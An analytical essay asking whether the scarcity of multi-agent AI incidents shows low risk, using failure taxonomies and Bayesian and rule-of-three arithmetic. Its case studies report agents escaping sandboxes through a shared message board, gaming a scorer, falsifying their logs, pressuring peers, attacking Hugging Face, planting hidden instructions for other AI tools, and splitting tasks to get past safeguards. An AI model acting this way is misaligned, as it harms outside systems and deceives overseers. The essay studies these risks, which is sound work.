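# What the scarcity of multi-agent AI incidents says about future risk

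## The question and the argument it turns on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by planning, acting through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and reacting to the results. Companies now run many agents, and these increasingly affect one another, either by design or because they happen to work on the same documents or websites. Researchers have warned that groups of agents could fail in ways that no single agent could. Agents might collude against the people they work for, fight over resources, or pass a mistake along until it does serious damage. So far, people have recorded few such failures.

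Multi-agent AI incidents may be scarce because the danger is small, or because agents have had little chance to fail together and some of the failures that did happen went unnoticed. The difference matters to a company that is about to connect its agents to a supplier's agents, because it has to decide how much reassurance to take from the record so far. Its other evidence is some experiments and a good deal of theory.

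### Agents alone and agents together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, plans how to make progress on a task. Other software carries out the plan, for example by running a program or filling in a form, and returns the result to the model, which plans again. A coding agent might run a test, read the error message, edit a file and run the test again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

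Self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based programs also run in loops. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line is not always clear. The choice of definition matters a lot because trading programs have interacted for decades, whereas agents that run on language models have only been improving quickly since late 2024.

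A system is multi-agent if it contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do so through messages, structured data, or a folder that both read and write. Two running copies of the same model count as two agents because each has its own task and context. Agents that interact only through a shared office calendar therefore form a multi-agent system, even if nobody intended them to.

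It matters a lot who owns the agents. Often one agent directs others on behalf of a single owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a literature review, in which a lead agent splits up the user's question and hands each part to a specialised subagent. The owner can rewrite every instruction, read every log and switch the system off, but the system can still go wrong. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request on in plain text to a booking agent. The booking agent fills in the missing details with its usual assumptions, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

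When agents have different owners, as when a buyer's agent haggles with a seller's agent, neither owner can inspect or correct the other side, and their interests diverge. Some of these agents interact on a platform whose rules bind everyone, but on the open internet there may be no common rules. A firm's agent can also start dealing with other owners' agents without the firm noticing. For example, its customer-service agent may deal only with humans until a customer sends an agent instead.

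### Four ways of failing together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures into three modes, according to whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' goals coincide.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. For example, drivers are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, but if half do each, they will crash even though nobody wants to. Strictly defined, miscoordination requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes. This is rare among humans, since even two teammates who both want to win would each like to score the deciding point, but it is easy to arrange among machines.

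Conflict is harmful competition between agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if everyone has one, the restaurants look full and nobody can get a table. Formally, conflict is any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition is broad enough to include both wars and overfished lakes.

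Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible did not want. Two bakeries on the same street that agree to keep bread expensive are colluding at their customers' expense. They can also collude without discussing it, if each learns that the other will match any price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Among AI agents, the term also covers joint cheating, such as when an agent that should check another's work lets errors through. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for agents coordinating to get around safety constraints that apply to each of them individually.

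A cascade is a chain in which one agent's failure causes failures in others, much as a message changes when children whisper it from one to the next in a game of telephone. Hammond and colleagues treat cascades as a mechanism that can lead to failure and class them under "network effects", one of seven risk factors. The other six are private information, selection pressures that favour bad behaviour, feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and new openings for attackers. A cascade is easy to confuse with a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings, just as pupils can all learn a wrong date from the same misprinted textbook without passing the error to one another.

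Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

### What counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024) distinguish actual from potential harm in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Both definitions expressly include interactions between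 AI systems.

A multi-agent incident is an event in which interaction between agents, rather than one agent alone, causes harm or a serious breach of what people intended. Unlike the OECD's definition, this one requires interaction but does not require harm. For example, if agents work together to defeat a test of their own behaviour, the breach matters even if it causes no damage.

Two self-driving cars could get in an ambulance's way if one pulls over to the right and the other to the left. This is an incident if they block the ambulance and the patient is harmed as a result, and a near miss if the ambulance just squeezes through. Selling both kinds of car in one city creates a hazard before any ambulance sets out. Hammond and colleagues simulated this clash with one language model trained on American rules for emergency vehicles and another trained on Indian ones. The pair failed to clear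 a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This laboratory demonstration is evidence of what can happen under conditions the experimenters chose.

People who keep records of agent failures use different criteria for what counts. The security company Enkrypt AI marks harm as real in its *Agent Incident* registry only if a real party suffered real consequences, so a proof of concept against a live system counts as a demonstration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excludes tests meant to provoke misbehaviour from its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The OECD's monitor includes an entry on research into interacting agents, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), which is labelled a "hazard". Anyone who adds up the monitor's entries without reading the labels will therefore count more multi-agent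 cases as real harm than Enkrypt's rule would allow.

### The argument from scarcity

The inference from a short record to a low risk needs four premises:

1. People have observed few multi-agent incidents.
2. Agents have interacted enough that a high risk would have shown itself.
3. People would have noticed and recorded the incidents that happened.
4. Future interaction among agents will resemble present interaction.

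Therefore, the future risk of multi-agent incidents is low.

The first three premises fit together by multiplication:

recorded incidents ≈ incident rate × exposure × detection probability

Exposure is the amount of agent interaction in which an incident could have happened. Detection probability is the chance that someone noticed an incident, recognised it as multi-agent and made it public. If few incidents are on record while exposure and detection probability are both high, the incident rate must be low. If one encounter between agents in a thousand ends in an incident, and half of all incidents come to light, a million encounters should leave about 500 on record. Finding only five would show that the true rate is lower. At the same rate, but with ten thousand encounters and one incident in twenty coming to light, the expected number on record is one half, so an empty record would be unsurprising.

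Premise 4 extends the low incident rate into the future, but a constant rate is not enough to keep risk low. If agents interact a thousand times as often, the same rate per interaction means a thousand times as many incidents. Risk also depends on severity, so the argument works only if future incidents are no worse than past ones, for example because agents will not have taken charge of more important things.

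A careful defender of the argument claims only that the short record of incidents is more probable if agents are fairly safe together than if they are dangerous, which makes the record evidence of safety but not proof. The defender need not deny that agents can collude or start cascades, because a list of ways a technology might fail doesn't show how often it will.

This is also how people come to trust most of the technology they use. Passengers board aircraft because a great many flights have landed safely, and few of them have studied the engineering. A new medicine is tested on a limited number of patients, and confidence in it grows as far more people take it and doctors report few serious side effects. People who want a similar safety record for AI look to the same fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine case studies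 in safety-critical industries, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to the extensive data on accidents and near misses that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations collect.

But the premises hold in aviation because people have worked to make them hold. Airlines log their flight hours, investigators examine crashes, and tomorrow's flights will mostly use the same aircraft as today's. Near-miss reports also show how close the system came to an accident in a year without one. Even then, a clean record can make people complacent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three past technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure.

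Giving the record no weight would be just as wrong. Absence of evidence fails to be evidence of absence only where the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway. Someone who would raise their estimate of the risk on hearing of a serious multi-agent incident must lower it, at least slightly, after a period in which they could have heard of one and did not. Otherwise the estimate could only rise. How far it should fall is a statistical question. The drop may be tiny, but it cannot be zero unless there was no chance of hearing of an incident.

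This matters because expert opinion on its own is alarming. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risks. For every kind, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 5%, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The paper states that these figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies. A record of real interactions is one of the few things that could correct them in either direction.

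No prominent writer on multi-agent systems seems to defend the argument from scarcity. The investor Marc Andreessen takes a somewhat similar view of AI risk in general. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he objects that claims of existential risk from AI lack testable content. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by contrast, Alistair Reid and three co-authors attribute the scarcity of public reports to companies' fear for their reputations and see compelling reasons to expect a spectacular failure soon. Hammond and colleagues think the risks have had too little attention partly because multi-agent systems are still rare, and they urge preparation now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a middle position, saying that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems "remains limited" but that the risks may grow as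 the systems become more common. All of this was written before July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The website Globaia classes the attack as an incident, not a hazard.

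## What has and has not been observed

The argument from scarcity rests on the claim that people have observed few multi-agent incidents. One place to check this is METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's wishes. METR began it for a report on February and March 2026 and adds cases as it finds them. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

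METR's summary gives no figure for how many of the 44 cases involved more than one agent. METR scores each case on how far the agent overstepped its task and how hard it tried to hide this, and neither score depends on the number of agents.

The catalogue includes a case only if an agent deliberately went against its user, so even an exact count would leave out other kinds of multi-agent failure. It would exclude the mix-up over the contractor's ticket to Sydney, because both agents were trying to help. It would also exclude a conflict between two agents that each serve their own user faithfully. Of the four ways agents can fail together, only collusion fits the catalogue well.

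The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate a rate either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, possibly because Anthropic discloses more than its competitors.

No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their logs.

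### The attack on Hugging Face

Before releasing its models, OpenAI measures how well they can hack, partly with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to break in through that weakness and bring back a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness is useless to an attacker, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Before July 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model.

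Each agent ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. But all the agents could install software from the same internal store, called Artifactory, and could see traces there of what others had fetched.

Agents had been using this store to communicate since May, starting during a task unrelated to hacking. According to a technical report from OpenAI (2026), the first message appeared on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not get a protein database file and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26 agents were using tips from the board to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On June 27 an alert led security staff to the board, but the staff on call advised that the run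 did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store and took it down. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the board, but the leaders who handled the outage still did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 and soon launched tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had access to the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, and any motive ascribed to the agents is inferred from that text.

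On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

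Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they could have handed in the answers. But some of them had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also go through the record of their work to check that they had broken in by the intended route. The agents therefore spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

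They did this as a group. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents passed parts of their assignments on to others, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have got as far alone. This is the main reason to treat the affair as a multi-agent incident rather than as several hundred agents misbehaving at the same time.

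The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. On July 10 one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers leak data, and that afternoon agents began running commands on the servers. By July 13 they had run commands on dozens of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for several internal systems. About 700 agents took part.

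OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a slightly different motive, with more weight on agents looking up solutions online. Each account may be right about different agents. OpenAI also describes many cases in which agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag, which fits the investigators' account better. Whatever their motive, the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

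The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI had not yet noticed it. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about suspicious activity inside its systems. According to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model had caused that activity. They had come across keys and code that the earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software store.

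### How joining spread

Early on July 11, an agent posted a working copy of another agent's method for getting data out of Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to work on the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period quickly joined in. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

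The figure could be this high because near-identical agents in the same predicament failed in the same way, or because the agents already attacking drew the others in.

Several facts point to a common cause. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, and those that did had selected themselves. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

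But there is also direct evidence that one agent can influence another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, reasoning that it should not harm infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. It would not have received that message if it had been working alone.

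Both explanations are probably partly true. Agents likely came to the board because they shared a model and had impossible tasks, then turned towards Hugging Face because of the messages. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the investigators analysed only agents that had used the board and could not compare them with similar agents that had never seen it.

Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, and another told it not to. A few agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report the swarm.

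### The limits of a six-day investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and a copy of the main message board. To check whether anything large was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so the figures for messages and agents are fairly reliable.

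Statements about what the agents were trying to do are less certain, because the three investigators could not read so much text in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These helpers made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so the stories they picked out may make the swarm look better coordinated than it was. The investigators did not notice the helpers lying, but admit that they might have missed some lies.

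Some of the agents had also tampered with the transcripts. To get past the imaginary inspection, they had developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such false entries. All the false entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI also set the scope, which ran from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards of May and most of June, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The last omission matters most for judging how common such incidents are. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that, apart from redactions they marked, it removed nothing important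 to their conclusions. The investigators accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

### What informed people had expected

Cotra has since listed five things she had wrong when the investigation began. She already knew from OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had launched some helpers. She was surprised to find 1,200 separate agents working together. She had seen reports of agents leaving notes for each other but took these for a garbled account of something harmless, when in fact there were several message boards. She had also thought the agents were after answer keys. She was struck by how willing they were to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and by how much effort they put into falsifying their records. Until then, she had not seen agents make sophisticated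 attempts to cover up misbehaviour.

This is one person's recollection, written after the event. But Cotra studies AI risk professionally and had little reason to expect good behaviour from the agents. If she underestimated the attack even after OpenAI had announced it, most people would presumably have thought it unlikely in June.

Anderson disagrees, writing that all of this had been anticipated. He points out that Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 of groups of agents with dangerous goals or abilities that no single member has, and that other researchers had written about rogue swarms. The two views are compatible, because the warnings described the kind of event correctly but did not specify when it would happen or how many agents would join. Someone who had relied on the short record of incidents in June 2026 would have been wrong about both.

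### Agents that reused each other's accounts

A second case came to light within weeks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 tests of hacking ability on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions in ten of these runs that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

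In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

One agent did most of this. In the smaller, multi-agent part, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It added instructions for using accounts and files that it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Anderson's summary describes the agents as coordinating while they pressured the volunteer, which goes somewhat further than AISI's own account.

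AISI's case involved another company's model in another organisation's tests, so agents finding and helping each other without permission is not purely a product of how OpenAI trained one research model. In both cases, many agents worked on the same hard problems at about the same time, and all of them could write somewhere that the others could read. AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, which led agents to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the misconfiguration cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

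OpenAI's agents had to break through controls to get online, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they thought the situation was part of a fictional test.

The Mythos 5 agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read and obey them, a tactic not used in the attack on Hugging Face. One owner's agent was thus trying to take control of another owner's agents, although as far as AISI knows the attempt caused no harm.

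### Which cases count

All of this happened in tests, with some safeguards off. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring and had removed the filters that normally block hacking. Such cases may be a poor guide to products that people actually use, and OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

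These figures deserve some caution, since OpenAI produced them after the incident and had tuned its monitoring with it in mind. They are evidence about how often such incidents happen, not about whether this one counts. Hugging Face was a real company and suffered losses, so the attack meets even Enkrypt AI's strict rule for harm. Testing is also part of how AI companies operate, and it involves running a great many agents. The first message board did not even arise in a hacking test.

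The attack also counts as a multi-agent incident, although all the agents belonged to OpenAI, because the definition requires only that agents affect each other. Common ownership meant that OpenAI could shut every agent down once it understood what was happening, which would be much harder if the agents had belonged to many firms. The 700 attackers do not count as 700 separate incidents, because they were mostly copies of one model, in one set of tests, sharing one board. The July agents also did not discover the board independently, since they had gone through training while the earlier board existed. For estimating a rate, everything that happened at OpenAI between May and July is probably closer to one incident than to five.

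Cases in which people gave the orders are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the key steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Groups of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. One part of the system split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate agents. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

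Anderson counts this as a multi-agent incident because splitting up the work got the campaign past Anthropic's safeguards. He has a point, since a single agent that saw the whole plan would have been more likely to refuse. But the agents did what the people running them wanted, and those people could have split up the work by hand. The campaign is good evidence that criminals and spies can use groups of agents, but it belongs in a separate count because it doesn't show how often agents fail together when nobody wants them to.

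Simple automation is the easiest of these cases to exclude, although it can look very similar. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a large part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, failed for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to two copies of a program that keeps the internet addresses of a widely used database up to date. One copy was running late with an old list. The other had just finished installing a new list and was starting to delete outdated ones. The late copy wrote its old list over the new one, and the other copy then deleted the old list as outdated. This left the database with no address, and people had to repair it by hand.

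The failure then spread to the system that starts new virtual servers, which depended on the database. When the database came back, that system collapsed under the backlog. Servers that did start had incomplete network settings, so automatic checks marked healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service. People phoning call centres that relied on AWS heard a busy tone or silence.

The AWS outage was a cascade that began when two programs interfered with each other while both were following their rules. But AWS mentions no AI agents, and the programs it describes did not plan anything. Anyone who counts the outage as an incident would also have to count, as exposure, all the years in which such programs have run side by side without trouble, not just the time AI agents have been in use.

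Ordinary use of AI agents has produced at least one smaller possible multi-agent incident. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page includes a July 2026 report by Matt Shumer, an AI investor. He asked a GPT-5.6 Sol agent to clean up his computer, and it accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory. The report also mentions a second agent assigned to review. If the reviewer let the mistake through or contributed to it, this would be a multi-agent incident involving agents with a single owner.

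### The record by kind of failure

A strict count therefore includes one very large incident at OpenAI and a small one at AISI, with Shumer's files as a possible third. The first premise is still true, because people have observed few multi-agent incidents, but it no longer suggests that nothing serious has happened. Until July 2026, the record contained no large case of agents joining forces by themselves. Anyone defending the argument now has to explain why the OpenAI incident, which the company did not notice for more than a week, should not raise the estimate of future risk.

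Most of the known cases involve collusion, always between agents working for the same organisation. There was some conflict and miscoordination inside OpenAI's swarm, where agents complained that others were blocking their work and ignoring requests to pause. Agents with different owners did not seriously harm each other in any of these cases. No failure spread from one organisation's agents to another's either, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face found ordinary servers there. Either kind of event may have happened elsewhere, and a cascade across several firms would be easy to mistake for unrelated faults.

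The table sorts the cases by whether they touched real systems or people, regardless of whether they began in a test. It leaves out the GTG-1002 campaign and the AWS outage. Two of the laboratory results come from experiments with Claude that Anderson describes.

| Way of failing | Real systems or people involved | Seen only inside tests | Missing from these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | OpenAI's agents blocked one another's work during the attack on Hugging Face | Simulated self-driving cars failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle | Serious harm in ordinary use, unless the deletion of Shumer's files qualifies |
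| Conflict | Some OpenAI agents took destructive action against others' data transfers; a Mythos 5 agent tried to hijack outsiders' AI tools, with no known harm | Claude agents with clashing goals sabotaged one another, as Anderson reports | Serious harm from conflict between different owners' agents |
| Collusion | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face; agents in AISI's tests reused accounts that another agent had left for them | Claude agents formed cartels in a simulated business, as Anderson reports | Collusion between agents that work for different organisations |
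| Cascade | Stolen credentials and the decision to attack spread from agent to agent; later agents used keys left by earlier ones | A method for falsifying records spread to about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts | Spread from one organisation's agents to another's |

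## How much agents have interacted, and what zero incidents can show

There are still no recorded cases of some kinds of failure, such as serious harm between agents with different owners. How reassuring that is depends on how much agents have interacted, which people have measured only partially.

### How much silence is worth

The philosopher Elliott Sober has studied the same problem with fossils. A fossil halfway in form between two living species is evidence that the species share an ancestor. It is less obvious what biologists should conclude if they search for one and find nothing. Sober applies the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. By this test, a failed search is evidence against a shared ancestor, but perhaps only very weak evidence.

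Suppose, for illustration, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor and had a one in ten chance of existing otherwise, and that biologists find fossils of only one in a hundred of the forms that existed. A find is then ten times as probable with a shared ancestor as without one (1% against 0.1%). The probability of finding nothing is 99% with a shared ancestor and 99.9% without, so finding nothing should barely change anyone's mind.

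Bayes' rule turns such a ratio into a revised estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

For AI agents, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if agents are dangerous together, divided by its probability if they are fairly safe. Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, and odds of 3 to 75%.

This example compares two hypotheses, again with invented numbers. Agents cause an average of 2 incidents per unit of exposure if the risk is high, and 0.1 if it is low. The unit could be a billion messages or a year of activity at some fixed level, since its size doesn't affect the arithmetic. Someone with no idea which hypothesis is right starts at even odds. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number and e is about 2.718. The chance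 of exactly one is m × e^(−m).

| Observation | Its probability if risk is high | Its probability if risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Probability of high risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident in a full unit | 13.5% | 90.5% | 0.15 | 13% |
| No incident in a tenth of a unit | 81.9% | 99.0% | 0.83 | 45% |
| One incident in a tenth of a unit | 16.4% | 1.0% | 16.5 | 94% |

A full unit without incidents is strong evidence of safety, because dangerous agents would probably have caused one by then. After a tenth of a unit, no incidents are expected whether or not agents are dangerous, so the estimated probability that they are dangerous falls only from 50% to 45%. People may therefore disagree about how reassuring the record is only because they disagree about how much agents have interacted.

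### Why one incident outweighs a short silence

In the same tenth of a unit, a single incident raises the probability of high risk from 50% to 94%. The increase is large because an incident so early is unlikely under either hypothesis but much less likely if agents are fairly safe, not because the method is biased towards alarm. The less exposure there has been, the closer the likelihood ratio for zero incidents gets to 1, the value at which the estimate doesn't change. The ratio for one incident gets closer to 20, which is the high rate divided by the low one.

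Before looking at the record for that tenth of a unit, someone at even odds should expect a 90% chance of finding no incidents, which would lower their estimate by about 5 points. They should expect a 10% chance of finding at least one, which would raise it by about 45 points. Weighted by their chances, the fall and the rise cancel out. If they did not, the person could predict which way their estimate would move on average, and should already have moved it.

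If agents had interacted only a little by July 2026, the quiet years before then justified only a small drop in the estimated risk, and the attack on Hugging Face could more than reverse that drop.

How much more is hard to say, because comparing only two hypotheses exaggerates the effect. Once the incident makes the low rate implausible, all the lost probability goes to the high rate, even though a rate in between might fit just as well. If we add a medium hypothesis of 0.5 incidents per unit and start with a third of the probability on each, one incident in a tenth of a unit raises the probability of high risk from 33% to 74%. The odds rise by a factor of about 6, compared with almost 17 with only two hypotheses.

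The absence of incidents is also less conclusive with three hypotheses. A full unit without incidents cuts the probability of high risk to 8% but leaves medium risk at 37%. With only two hypotheses, anyone who rejected high risk had to accept low risk, even though they might only have learned that agents do not fail together all the time.

The weakest part of applying Bayes' rule here is the inputs, because no theory gives the number of incidents that dangerous agents should cause per billion messages. That number has to be guessed, and the guess can determine the conclusion. For example, someone who thinks that problems start only when groups of agents pass a certain size will expect no incidents below that size, so seeing none won't change their estimate of the risk.

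### The rule of three

When a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, medical researchers calculate how common the side effect could be without making that result very unlikely. This calculation doesn't require prior odds or a list of hypotheses.

Suppose each of n interactions between agents has the same small chance p of causing an incident, and that the interactions are independent. The chance that none of them causes one is

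(1 − p)^n

As p rises, a clean record becomes less probable. By convention, researchers set the limit at the value of p for which a clean record has a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, zero events in n trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the chance of an event in any one trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that lets researchers choose a higher confidence level. At 99%, the bound is about 4.6/n.

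A million interactions without an incident therefore put the upper bound on the incident rate at 3 in a million. That is probably safe enough for a company that expects a few thousand interactions a year. But if the whole economy runs a billion such interactions, the same record is consistent with up to 3,000 incidents.

The rule also shows that the invented example proved little. After a tenth of a unit of exposure with no incidents, the upper bound is 30 incidents per unit. After a full unit it is 3, which is still above the 2 that the high-risk hypothesis predicted. The bound falls to 2 only after one and a half units with no incidents.

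People who worry about AI could easily misuse this upper bound by treating it as an estimate. Ten interactions without an incident give a bound of roughly 30%, but only because ten is a small number. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale, because voluntary reports are a poor guide to frequency. The result can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, it would be wrong to say that the risk from agents is 3/n when we know only that it is probably no higher.

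The formula assumes that someone would have noticed an event in any of the n trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries in a town. If 99% of residents report none, burglary is at least rare, but if only 10% have answered, it may not be. Missed multi-agent incidents would weaken the bound in the same way.

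Assuming that trials are independent is a bigger problem for AI agents than for patients. If a million interactions came in a thousand batches, each made up of copies of one agent in the same situation, the copies in a batch might either all fail or all behave. There would then be only a thousand independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand. Real agents are less uniform, but many share a model and similar instructions.

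### What to count

Anyone applying the rule must first decide what n counts. Drug researchers can count patients or patient-years, the total number of years patients spent on the drug. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, the right calculation depends on which they choose. The choice also affects which side effects they can detect. Ten people who take a drug for a year and 3,650 people who take it for a day both make ten patient-years, but only the first group could show a side effect that takes months to develop.

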